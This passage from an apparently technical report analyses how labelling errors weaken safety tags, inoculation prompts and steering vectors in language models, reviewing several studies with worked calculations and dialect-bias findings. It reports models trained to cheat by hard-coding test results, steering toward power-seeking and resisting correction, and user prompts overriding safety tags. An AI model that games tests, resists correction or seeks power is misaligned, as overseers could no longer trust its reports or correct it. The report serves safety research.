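The same updating takes place when a user, rather than the model, has written the text so far. It is easiest to calculate with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A 90% chance is odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds of toxic text with a prompt and a tag = odds with the prompt alone × the tag's factor

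For the good tag, the factor is the share of toxic passages that the labeller leaves unflagged, divided by the share of harmless passages that it leaves unflagged:

(1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105

For the bad tag it is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), or 18. Neither factor depends on the base rate.

If a prompt alone makes toxic text 90% likely, the good tag reduces the odds from 9 to 0.95, which is a probability of 49%. The table shows the effect of both tags on other prompts.

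| Chance of toxic text from the prompt alone | With the good tag | With the bad tag | Control range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 95% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 49% | 99.4% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 91% | 99.9% | 0.09 |

The good tag removes about nine tenths of toxic outputs when they are rare, but less than half when 90% of a prompt's outputs would otherwise be toxic, and less than a tenth when 99% would be. To bring the 90% down to 1%, the tag would have to multiply the odds of a toxic output by about 0.001, which requires a sensitivity of about 99.9%.

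Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide some evidence that language models combine influences in this way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic person. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with that personality, and they also added a steering vector of varying strength. The probability of an answer that matched the personality closely followed the formula

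log odds = *a* × steering strength + *b* + *γ* × *N*^(1 − *α*)

where *N* is the number of examples and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on strengths that the team had left out of the fitting. Adding on the log scale is the same as multiplying odds, so the steering vector acts much as a tag does in the calculation. Because probabilities change fastest near 50%, a small addition to either influence could suddenly change the model's behaviour.

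The experiment used steering vectors rather than tags, so it supports the calculation only indirectly. Each further example also counted for less than the one before, whereas a perfect learner would give independent examples equal weight, so a real model may need more prompting to override a tag. But the tag's factor is fixed after training, while a user can keep adding to the prompt. By contrast, developers can strengthen a steering vector, although Bigelow and colleagues found that it stops working predictably if they strengthen it too much.

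In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo and colleagues argue that a tag can fully determine which source a model imitates, whatever the prompt contains. They imagine a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few Reddit-like sentences from a user can push it into writing like Reddit. A model that receives the source as a separate tag doesn't need to infer it. This holds if the tag is always correct. When some Reddit pages carry the Wikipedia tag, the tag leaves the source slightly uncertain, and Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can again influence what the model writes.

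Their own system mostly avoids this problem because its tags record which features were active in the text. That record is accurate by definition, even if the features' names describe them only loosely.

### Losing control when the labels are right

A prompt can also outweigh a tag whose labels contain no errors. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, trained BART, an early language model, to write headlines for news articles. A tag specified a short or a long headline, with the boundary at 55 characters. Labels based on character counts are hard to get wrong, so a perfect learner would have followed the tag every time.

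The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the length of the article's original headline, but only 64.1% of the time when the code specified the other length. The team traced this gap to the articles. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, as did articles that mentioned certain news outlets. A classifier given only the article predicted the headline's length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long". The headline model had evidently learned the same patterns and was partly relying on them instead of the code. Label errors would presumably weaken the code's control further, since they also make the code less reliable.

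The team tried two ways to break the link between article and length. One was to resample the training data so that unusual combinations, such as a short headline on an article that would normally get a long one, appeared more often. They weighted each example by 1 ÷ (the probability of its attribute given its context). For headlines, this raised control only from 78% to 79% on a test set with equal numbers of short and long ones.

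Resampling is risky when a labeller supplies the tags because, as Chai and colleagues note, a wrong label often looks like a rare combination. Suppose 1,000 passages have openings that make toxic text 99% likely. The labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity leaves about 109 unflagged, and 99 of those are toxic. Good tags are unusual for such openings, so resampling would give each mislabelled passage about nine times the normal weight.

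The other method, feedback-aware self-training, gives the paper its name. For each context, the trained model generates a new output under every code except the original text's. A classifier discards outputs that do not match their codes, and the team retrains the model on the original data plus the remaining outputs. Control rose from 78.0% to 82.5% on headlines, from 76.5% to 87.1% on sentences for reviews of scientific papers, and from 68.1% to 80.5% on search advertisements.

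The classifier was essential, as control fell to 73%, below the level of the original model, when the team kept the 38% of new headlines it had discarded. A weaker classifier reduced control on advertisements only from 80.5% to 76.6%, so the classifier did not have to be especially good. The gain on advertisements may be partly an artefact, since the classifier that filtered the new examples also scored the results. Human judges found a smaller improvement, from 52.1% to 58.4%.

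### What the model gains from reading the tag

Training rewards a model for predicting text well. If the text so far already reveals everything that the tag would, the model predicts equally well without the tag and has no reason to learn to use it. Castillo and colleagues express this as a theorem. The most that a model can improve its predictions by reading the tag is

I(*Y*; *F* | *C*),

the information that the tag *F* provides about the coming text *Y* beyond what the context *C* already provides. They therefore designed their training data to make this quantity large. They spliced documents, so that a segment often followed text from somewhere else and the context was a poor guide to it. In a comparison of models with about 400 million parameters, splicing increased steerability by 12.2% at the highest steering strength, with no loss of fluency. It seemed to make steering slightly worse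 in ordinary models that had no separate channel for tags.

The theorem also helps to show how much label errors reduce the incentive to learn a tag. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. At the start of a passage, before there is any context, a perfect tag in the half-toxic collection provides 1 bit per passage, and the imperfect labeller's tag provides 0.62 bits. In the 1% collection, a perfect tag provides only 0.08 bits, because guessing "harmless" would nearly always be right without it, and the imperfect tag provides 0.03 bits. That is very little information spread over several hundred tokens. Perfect learning is therefore a more doubtful assumption for rare behaviours than for common ones, at least when the tag's errors are random. If the errors depend on the content of the text, the tag also carries information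 about that content, which adds to the incentive to learn it.

Models that do learn to rely on tags may become worse at reading the context. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial text, with and without information about its type. The models given this information were worse at inferring the type from a short prompt, but about as good with a long one. A model trained with safety tags might similarly need a longer prompt to recognise the type of text when a user leaves the tag out.

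### Sampling settings and unusual prompts

The calculated rates apply when the program samples at temperature 1, picking each token with the probability the model gives it. Many applications use a lower temperature, which favours the more likely tokens and so tends to increase the share of whichever kind of text is already in the majority. Under the bad tag in the 1% collection, where 85% of passages are harmless, the toxic share would probably fall below 15%. The size of the drop depends on how early toxic and harmless passages begin to differ.

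Developers can also strengthen a tag while the model is writing. Chai and colleagues tested a method that multiplies the probability of each possible text by the probability that a text like it would carry the requested tag. With random label errors, this applies the tag's factor twice, so the good tag's factor would fall from 0.105 to 0.011. The prompt that makes toxic text 90% likely would then produce it 9% of the time instead of 49%. In the main experiment, the method raised control from 78.0% to 82.7%, about as much as the retraining did.

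The remaining assumption is that people use the model on text like its training data. This can fail even if the overall base rate stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are hostile and have a 90% chance of producing toxic text, while the other 99,000 have a 0.1% chance. Without a tag, about 1% of the outputs are toxic, as in the 1% collection. The good tag reduces this to 0.50%, rather than the 0.11% expected from the base rate alone, because the hostile prompts still produce about 490 toxic outputs.

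The two figures differ because hostile openings rarely carry the good tag in training. The labeller flags most of the toxic passages that follow them, so only about 185 of 1,000 such openings get the good tag. A developer who attaches the good tag to every request attaches it to all 1,000 hostile prompts. To predict the toxic share in use, the developer needs to know both how common the behaviour is on average and how likely different users' prompts are to elicit it.

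## Experiments that put in wrong labels on purpose

A perfect learner would reproduce the mixture of text under each tag, including the mislabelled text. To see how closely real models do this, researchers can take data with known correct labels, make a chosen share of the labels wrong, and train on the result. Several teams have done this with image generators, fine-tuned chatbots, steering vectors and a method for deleting knowledge from a model. None of these experiments tested Korbak and colleagues' design, which uses good and bad tokens in pretraining, so the evidence for that design is indirect. The papers also rarely include predictions for a perfect learner. Unless stated otherwise, the predictions given here were calculated for this report from the papers' published numbers.

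### Wrong class labels in image generators

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained image generators on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes, such as cats and ships) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Each generator was conditioned on the picture's class, which served as the tag. They replaced a chosen share of the class labels with a different class picked at random, and trained for longer when there were more errors so that every generator saw the same amount of correctly labelled data. After training, they requested random classes and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the requested class in the generated image.

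When the classes are equally large and the errors are random, a share *e* of wrong labels puts a share *e* of wrong pictures under each tag. Let *A* be the score of the generator trained on correct labels, and *C* the number of classes. A generator that copied the mixture perfectly would then score

(1 − *e*) × *A* + *e* × (1 − *A*) ÷ (*C* − 1)

The second part covers pictures of another class that the classifier mistakes for the requested one. It adds at most about a third of a percentage point here.

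| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-100, measured | CIFAR-100, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | | 65.2% | |
| 9% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 54.3% | 59.3% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 72.5% | 38.9% | 50.3% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 62.9% | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 47.4% | 17.0% | 32.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the decline that Peng and Jin call catastrophic would appear in any generator that learned the labels faithfully, errors included. With half the labels wrong, their generator's score fell by 53 points, and a perfect learner's would have fallen by 47. The gap between the two grew with the error rate.

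On CIFAR-100 the gap is much larger. With half the labels wrong, the generator produced the requested class only about half as often as a perfect learner would have. It had learned the classes less well even from correct labels, scoring 65%, while a classifier of the same type recognised 79% of real CIFAR-100 pictures. On CIFAR-10 the two figures were 94% and 95%. Each CIFAR-100 class also has only a tenth as many training pictures. Wrong labels presumably do more damage when a model has barely learned what a tag means. That is worrying for rare behaviours, where training puts little pressure on the model to learn the tag.

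A standard measure of the pictures' realism stayed roughly stable across error rates, so the generators were mostly producing good pictures of the wrong things. Na and colleagues and Thekumparampil and colleagues both found that wrong labels also reduced picture quality, which fits the mixture calculation less well than this result does.

### Errors in the text and errors in the tag

The same paper describes language models as "remarkably resilient" to bad data, but its experiment does not test whether they cope well with wrong tags. Peng and Jin trained GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on web pages. They put errors in the tokens that the model was supposed to predict, but not in the preceding text that it conditions on, where a tag would go. At the highest error rate, they replaced half of the tokens to be predicted with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

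The model's average loss on clean text rose by 0.72, from 2.87 to 3.59. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token, so lower is better. Peng and Jin consider the increase modest, and it is almost exactly what a perfect learner would show. Half of the training answers were random, so a perfect learner would give half of its probability to random tokens. That would halve the probability of the real next token and add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss.

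The "resilient" language model and the "catastrophic" CIFAR-10 generator both came close to copying their training data, errors included. Their results look different because one score is a logarithm and the other is a percentage. At temperature 1, about half the tokens sampled from this GPT-2 would presumably be nonsense, so few users would call it resilient.

Classifiers were also robust to wrong labels. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 73.8% to 74.8% on the full ImageNet collection of more than a million photographs. Peng and Jin attribute the rise to the extra training. A classifier outputs the most likely label for a picture, which is usually still the right one when errors are random. But a generator, such as a language model conditioned on behaviour tags, draws from everything that carried the requested label, including the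 mislabelled examples.

The team also put flawed translations and summaries into the training data of two further models. At a 50% error rate, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and by 17.9% for summarising. They explain the difference by the length of the source text, since a long article constrains the output more than a single sentence does. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the explanation is right, models conditioned on good-or-bad tags should be especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because such a tag carries at most one bit and so constrains the output very little.

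### Missed examples under an ordinary prompt

Among these experiments, *Don't Inoculate Everything* comes closest to testing tags in a language model. Each of its six setups pairs an open model of 7 to 70 billion parameters with one desired trait and one unwanted trait. In one, Qwen 2.5 learns to answer in French but also to write in capitals. In another, OLMo 2 learns to use technical vocabulary and to give reckless financial advice. The team had two answers to every request, a *mixed* one with both traits and a *clean* one with only the desired trait, so they could swap one for the other without changing anything else.

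Three quarters of the training examples were mixed answers under an inoculation prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You give reckless financial advice." The remaining quarter was 250 clean answers, each repeated about five times under other prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The inoculation prompt therefore serves as a bad tag and the other prompts as a good tag. After training, the team gave the model prompts that did not ask for the trait and scored how strongly it appeared, from 0 to 100. They call the average score *leakage*.

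To imitate a filter that lets mixed examples through, the researchers replaced 5%, 25% or 50% of the clean answers with the mixed versions. These percentages measure how much of the group tagged as good was contaminated, not the share of mixed answers the filter missed, as the paper's term "false negatives" might suggest. The two can differ greatly when nearly all the data shows a trait, because even an excellent filter can let through enough mixed answers to badly contaminate a small clean group. At 5% contamination, 12 of the 250 answers were mixed, out of about 3,760 mixed answers in the whole training set. A filter that caught 99.7% of the mixed answers could produce that result, and one that caught about 97% could produce 50% contamination.

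The mixture calculation predicts leakage by interpolating linearly between the leakage without errors and a value for 100% contamination. That value is 85.4, the average under a standard prompt for models the team fine-tuned on mixed answers alone, with no inoculation prompt.

| Contamination of the clean group | Leakage, measured | Leakage, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | |
| 5% | 29.7 | 25.6 |
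| 25% | 43.8 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 53.9 |

The measured leakage is 4 to 6 points above the prediction each time. At higher contamination, this could be because 85.4 is the wrong endpoint, as it comes from one standard prompt while leakage is averaged over six families of prompts. A wrong endpoint can't explain the gap at 5% contamination, where twelve examples were wrong. Even if fully contaminated models scored the maximum of 100, a perfect learner's leakage would increase by only 3.9 points. The measured increase was 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 8.5), about twice as large.

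The excess also varied between setups. At 50% contamination, the increase was within about 3 points of the prediction for capitals, poetic style and dangerous sports advice, but 9 to 13 points above the prediction for sycophancy, medical advice and financial advice.

A likely reason is that models do not keep the two tags fully separate. Three quarters of the training examples showed the unwanted trait, and only the difference in prompts kept the models from showing it under ordinary prompts. A few examples of the trait under ordinary prompts weaken that contrast, so some of what the model learned under the inoculation prompt can then appear under ordinary prompts too. Another of the team's results supports this. With half of the clean group contaminated, replacing half of the mixed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones lowered leakage from 58.9 to 52.1. The examples under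 ordinary prompts were unchanged, so a model that kept the tags fully separate would have shown no difference. In the sycophancy setup, however, the extra clean answers did not reduce leakage.

The spillover occurs even when every label is correct. Models trained on clean answers alone had an average leakage of 15.8, compared with 22.4 for those trained on the correctly sorted mixture. Even the clean-trained models score above zero because the scoring models give ordinary answers a small score for each trait. Before any fine-tuning, the six models averaged 14.5 under the standard prompt.

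### False alarms under the inoculation prompt

A filter can also make the opposite mistake and put clean answers under the inoculation prompt. These errors hardly affected leakage, which was 21.7, 20.9 and 20.1 when clean answers made up 5%, 25% and 50% of the inoculated group. The 50% condition changed about 1,875 training examples, including repeats, but had a much smaller effect than the 5% condition for missed examples, which changed only 60. The mixture calculation predicts this asymmetry, because the tests for leakage never use the inoculation prompt.

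The errors do weaken the inoculation prompt itself. As the share of clean answers under it rose to 50%, the unwanted trait under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, as it would for a perfect learner. The paper presents this as a useful side effect, since a user who discovered the prompt would get less of the unwanted behaviour from it. But it would be a loss of control for a developer who needed a bad tag to produce harmful text on demand, for example to test a filter.

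This last comparison uses a rescaled score, on which 0 stands for the model before fine-tuning and 1 for a reference model fine-tuned only on mixed answers without the inoculation prompt. The team also set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The graph therefore cannot show whether a model displayed the trait more strongly under the inoculation prompt than the reference model did under ordinary prompts, and it could hide the first part of any decline. The rescaling also changes the leakage figures a great deal. The error-free models score 22.4 on the original scale and 0.115 on the rescaled one, and neither number is the percentage of their answers that were bad.

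The team chose its errors at random but acknowledges that a real filter might mostly miss subtle cases or particular topics. The team also kept the number of examples under each prompt fixed. In practice, a filter with more false alarms would usually leave fewer examples in the clean group, which has its own drawbacks.

### Swapped pairs in steering vectors

Random swaps should shorten a steering vector without changing its direction, as in the earlier example of one swapped pair in ten. If a labeller swaps a share *e* of the pairs, the vector keeps 1 − 2*e* of its length, so its length is zero when half the pairs are swapped.

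Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, ran this experiment on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They used six behaviours, including seeking power, seeking wealth and resisting correction. For each behaviour, they computed the vector from 800 pairs of answers, then used 200 multiple-choice questions to measure how far it moved the model towards the answer that shows the behaviour. They swapped up to 40% of the pairs and repeated each test three times. In a second version, they replaced pairs with sentences of random characters.

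The random sentences are a useful check on the arithmetic. A swapped pair cancels a correct one, but a nonsense pair has no consistent difference between its two halves, so it should contribute roughly nothing. With nonsense pairs, the vector should therefore keep 1 − *e* of its length.

| Share of pairs affected | Length left after swaps | Length left after nonsense | Multiplier that restores length after swaps |
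|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5 |

Anderson and colleagues' measurements agree with this pattern. Swapped pairs shortened the vector much more than nonsense did, and neither changed its direction much. Swapping up to 10 or 20% of pairs did little harm to steering, but swapping more than 20% considerably weakened it for most behaviours. Nonsense had only a small effect, even at 40%. By the calculation, 20% swaps and 40% nonsense both leave the vector at 60% of its length, which is consistent with steering still working at both levels.

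The way the team set the steering strength may explain why a vector could lose 40% of its length with so little effect. For each model and behaviour, they chose the largest multiplier at which the effect of the correct vector was still growing, then used it for all the corrupted versions. If the effect was already levelling off near that multiplier, shortening the vector would reduce the effect only slightly at first. A developer who uses a smaller multiplier might notice the damage sooner.

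Repeating the test with ten times as many pairs made the results less variable, but the swaps did just as much harm, as measurement-error theory predicts for random error in a predictor.

Since swapped pairs leave the vector's direction largely intact, a developer should be able to repair the vector by raising the multiplier. Anderson and colleagues infer from their measurements of the vector's geometry that swapped pairs would have almost no effect if the strength were tuned after computing the vector, but their own tests held the strength fixed. The repair probably has a limit, because a larger multiplier also enlarges any small error in the direction. At 40% swaps, that error would grow fivefold. Tuning also requires either some correctly labelled questions for finding the right strength or an estimate of *e* from a checked sample.

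The team tested a different repair, which replaces the average with one that outliers affect less. The method, by Lee and Valiant, starts from the ordinary average, gives less weight to points far from it, and averages again. It brought steering almost back to the level of correct data until swaps reached 40%, and it made almost no difference when the data was already correct. It worked mainly by restoring the vector's length. Swapped answers sit among answers of the opposite kind, so many are probably far enough from the average to get less weight, but at 40% they are no longer a clear minority.

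Other methods for the same purpose did much worse. Most gave nearly the same result as the ordinary average, and one often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the activations do not have the bell-shaped distribution that those methods assume. The successful method became less reliable when the wrong pairs came from a related behaviour. Such pairs can change the vector's direction as well as shorten it.

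### Missed examples in weights that can be removed

In the experiments described so far, the model stored what it learned from a missed example in the same part of the network as everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) studies a training method meant to keep unwanted knowledge in one part of the network. The method reserves a small set of weights, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, for the topic the developer wants to remove. Text that a labeller marks as belonging to the topic can change only those weights. When the model reads text that the labeller confidently marks as unrelated, the program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero. Text without a confident label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

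To test the effect of labelling errors, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on short children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the model's Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units for Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories left unlabelled, which is the labeller's miss rate (1 minus its sensitivity). This share is not comparable with the contamination percentages in *Don't Inoculate Everything*.

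They compared the method with ordinary filtering, which drops the labelled Spanish stories and trains on the rest. Filtering failed quickly, as even a few missed stories considerably improved the model's predictions of Spanish text. With reserved weights, Spanish came back much more slowly as the miss rate rose, and the model was worse at Spanish than the filtered one at every miss rate above zero. Its English was also slightly worse. An earlier version of the same idea did worse on both languages.

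The mixture calculation does not explain why filtering fails so fast, because it covers only how often a model starts writing in Spanish. If 1% of the remaining stories are Spanish, a perfect learner begins about 1% of its stories in Spanish. The team measured how well the model predicts Spanish text once it has read some, when the language is no longer in doubt. A model that rarely writes Spanish can still predict it well. With dangerous knowledge, low contamination likewise keeps harmful text rare in ordinary use, but may do little against a user who asks for it.

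The reserved weights seem to help because they absorb many of the missed examples. By the time the model is trained on an unlabelled Spanish story, the reserved weights already hold most of what it has learned about Spanish, and they are active while it processes the story. Further learning then tends to happen there too. The team measured the effect of unlabelled Spanish stories and found that they mainly changed the reserved weights. As models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of what they learned about Spanish ended up in the other weights. These models are tiny by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

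A second experiment used a real classifier's labels instead of planted errors. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model with reserved weights on English Wikipedia, tried to remove its knowledge of biology, and compared it with models trained on filtered data. One filter dropped only biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any level of general ability, the model with reserved weights knew less biology than either filtered model, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach that level. The knowledge also seems to have been mostly removed rather than hidden, because the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the normal level, as many as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 13 million.

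The method's three-way labels are part of its appeal. A labeller that must call everything good or bad makes most of its mistakes on doubtful cases, and the pipeline treats those guesses like any other label. Shilov and colleagues mention a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was relevant. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data. With reserved weights, a developer could leave doubtful text unlabelled and lose less of it.

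In conditioned models, the error rate alone does not determine the damage. The mixture calculation assumes that the model learns equally from every example under a tag. A training method can change that, and this one appears to make each missed example less harmful. None of these experiments combined reserved weights with tags.

### When a weaker model's labels gave better results

One experiment appears to show that worse labels can lead to better results. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model on its own answers. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B to cheat on tasks, for instance by hard-coding test results. The cheating model then answered new prompts, a selection rule picked or revised the answers, and they trained the model on the result. This alone reduced cheating. To see whether the source of the answers mattered,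 they replaced a quarter or half of them with answers from another 8-billion-parameter model or from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model. The table gives the change in cheating, averaged over five selection methods.

| Share of answers replaced | With the 8B model's answers | With the 70B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

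Using more answers from the weaker model reduced cheating, but using more from the stronger model barely reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that developers who are unsure of their labels' quality may do better with labels from a weaker model. The experiment gives little support for applying that advice to behaviour labels.

The paper's "labels" are whole answers that the model learns to imitate, not tags attached to text, so the "noise" was in the text itself, as in the GPT-2 experiment. The paper doesn't report how often the replacement answers contained cheating. If the 8B model's answers contained less cheating than the ones they replaced, they were better training data for this purpose, whatever the model's general ability. The same could be true of the 70B model's answers, so this can't explain the whole pattern, but without those counts we can't tell which set contained more errors.

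The reported details also have problems. The two results in the top row differ by more than 5 points, even though no answers had been replaced in either case and the conditions were therefore the same. This gap shows how much these averages can move by chance, but the decline from −24.9% to −2.4% is too large to dismiss on that basis. According to the main text, the weaker answers came from the instruction-tuned 8B model, but according to the appendix, they came from the base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The paper elsewhere defines changes in percentage points, but a fall of 39.0 points is impossible because the cheating rate before this training was only 22.8%. The figures must be relative changes, which would put the best result at a cheating rate of about 14%.

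One of several explanations Africa and Mani suggest is that the 8B model's answers were closer in style to what the trained model already wrote. Their other tests suggest that the source of the answers matters more than how carefully the method selects them.

A cleaner test would keep the text fixed and change only the tags. Two labellers with known error rates would tag the same passages, and the team would train a separate model on each set of tags. Ye and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this design, although its labels were a classifier's targets rather than tags. It showed that less accurate labels can give a better result if their mistakes are random and the more accurate labels' mistakes depend on the content of the text.

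## Errors that follow the content of the text

Real labellers misjudge some dialects, topics and formats far more often than others, whereas the calculations so far assumed that they were equally likely to misjudge any harmless passage. The conditioned model learns this pattern along with the behaviour, so the bad tag comes to mean "toxic, or the sort of text that the labeller mistakes for toxic". Like random errors, these errors weaken control. They also cause switching tags to change features of the text that the developer never meant to control.

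### What the tag comes to mean

Let *x* be a passage and *b* its true behaviour, toxic or harmless. A perfect learner's output under a tag is the mixture

p(*x* | tag) = sum over *b* of P(*b* | tag) × p(*x* | *b*, tag)

The first factor is the share of toxic or harmless passages under the tag, which the earlier calculations already covered. The second describes what those passages are like. When errors are random, the harmless passages under the bad tag are a fair sample of all harmless passages, so p(*x* | *b*, tag) is simply p(*x* | *b*). When errors depend on content, the sample is biased, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the bias:

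p(*x* | harmless, bad tag) = p(*x* | harmless) × (chance that the labeller flags *x*) ÷ (average chance that it flags a harmless passage)

If the labeller flags one kind of harmless text four times as often as it flags harmless text on average, that kind's share of the harmless passages under the bad tag will be four times its share of all harmless passages.

Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 passages are in some dialect, and that 2% of passages are toxic both in the dialect and elsewhere. The labeller catches 90% of toxic passages everywhere, but its specificity is 70% for the dialect and 95% for other text. (The numbers are invented.)

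| | Dialect | Other text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 180 | 1,620 | 1,800 |
| Toxic, missed | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Harmless, flagged | 2,940 | 4,410 | 7,350 |
| Harmless, unflagged | 6,860 | 83,790 | 90,650 |

The dialect makes up 34% of the text under the bad tag and 7.6% under the good tag. With perfect labels, it would make up 10% under both.

This does not show in the labeller's overall sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 92.5%. A labeller with the same rates but random errors would produce the same toxic shares under the two tags, 20% and 0.22%, and so the same control range of 0.19.

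At the start of a passage, the tag provides 0.055 bits of information about whether the passage is toxic and 0.033 bits about whether it is in the dialect. But dialect tends to show in most sentences, while an insult may appear only once, so a model could plausibly learn the tag's association with dialect first.

The tags also control toxicity less well within the dialect. The bad tag multiplies the odds of toxic text by 18 in other text but by only 3 in the dialect, where so many of the flagged passages are harmless. The control range is 0.27 for other text and 0.05 for the dialect.

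A developer who uses only the good tag might accept the dialect making up 7.6% of the output instead of 10%. But strengthening the tag increases the loss, because the tag multiplies the odds of the dialect by 0.74 and strengthening it applies that factor again. Applying the factor twice reduces the dialect to 5.7% of the output, and applying it ten times reduces it to about 0.5%.

### Dialect bias in toxicity labels

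In the best-known study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier was 91.4% accurate overall, and more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on tweets in English typical of white Americans (87.5%). But among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. Its accuracy on African American English was probably high because the workers had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so "offensive" usually matched their label.

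Some of the workers' labels were probably wrong. In a second experiment, Sap and colleagues told some workers which dialect a tweet was likely to be in. These workers rated whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone at 0.44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 among workers who weren't told. If the original workers had mistaken harmless tweets for offensive ones, the classifier's real false-alarm rate for the dialect was higher than 46.3%. Having similar workers check a validation subsample would not reveal these errors, because they would make the same ones.

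In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) showed that using such labels can make a language model disproportionately worse at predicting text that mentions minority identities or is written in African American English. They made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, all of which relied on online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before another method was applied, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. With that method at its highest strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

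The direction of the effect matches the arithmetic for a strengthened tag, but the damage is much greater than the mixture formula predicts. Under an ordinary good tag, a perfect learner that has read a few sentences of a dialect would continue in it almost as well as before. Some of the extra damage probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, and some from methods that make "toxic" words less likely at every step. Xu and colleagues expected conditional language models to show the same bias but did not test one.

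The problem persists in newer labellers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) compared 19 language models' ratings of text in African American and standard English. Eighteen rated African American English as more toxic, by 0.091 on average. The gap in ratings of professional tone was much larger, at 0.774, and appeared in all 19 models. A tag for "quality" or "professionalism" may therefore pick up more dialect bias than a tag for toxicity. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a model from the makers of Detoxify. It may not be the version that Korbak and colleagues used for their control tokens. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Averages like these can also reflect real differences between the two sets of texts.

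*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined filters that developers use to clean pretraining data. Of 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, 13 were more likely to remove web pages in African American English than pages in white mainstream English. This measurement is itself uncertain, because another classifier decided which pages were in the dialect. When native speakers read a sample of pages from a different web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the pages that this classifier had assigned to it with at least 90% probability. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filters may have been right to remove some pages of this kind, so the result is weaker evidence of how they treat real speakers' writing than it first appears.

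### Formats and topics

Dialect is the most studied example, but any feature of a text that causes a labeller to make errors can become part of what a tag means. SafeLM's typical false alarms, for example, included website registration records and chemical safety sheets. If a developer turned SafeLM's scores into a tag, the tag would partly mean "registration record" or "chemical safety sheet".

That could affect the search that Maini and colleagues use, which drops possible continuations when the warning token is likely to follow. A user who asks how to store bleach might get an answer that avoids the wording of a safety sheet, even though the user needs that wording. This prediction comes from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it.

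Duplicate documents can make such errors more influential. Minder and colleagues scored each document once and gave its duplicates the same score. Their training collection deliberately repeats some documents two to seven times because of their quality, so a single false alarm can appear several times in training.

### Another behaviour in the steering data

A steering vector can pick up a side feature in the same way. Suppose a sycophancy labeller also reacts to politeness, so that 30% of its pairs contrast a polite answer with a blunt one. If the two behaviours are unrelated and their vectors are equally long, the resulting vector is 0.7 times the sycophancy vector plus 0.3 times the politeness vector. Raising the multiplier by 43% restores sycophancy to full strength but also raises the politeness part to 0.43. A larger multiplier therefore makes this side effect worse, although it does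 correct for pairs swapped at random.

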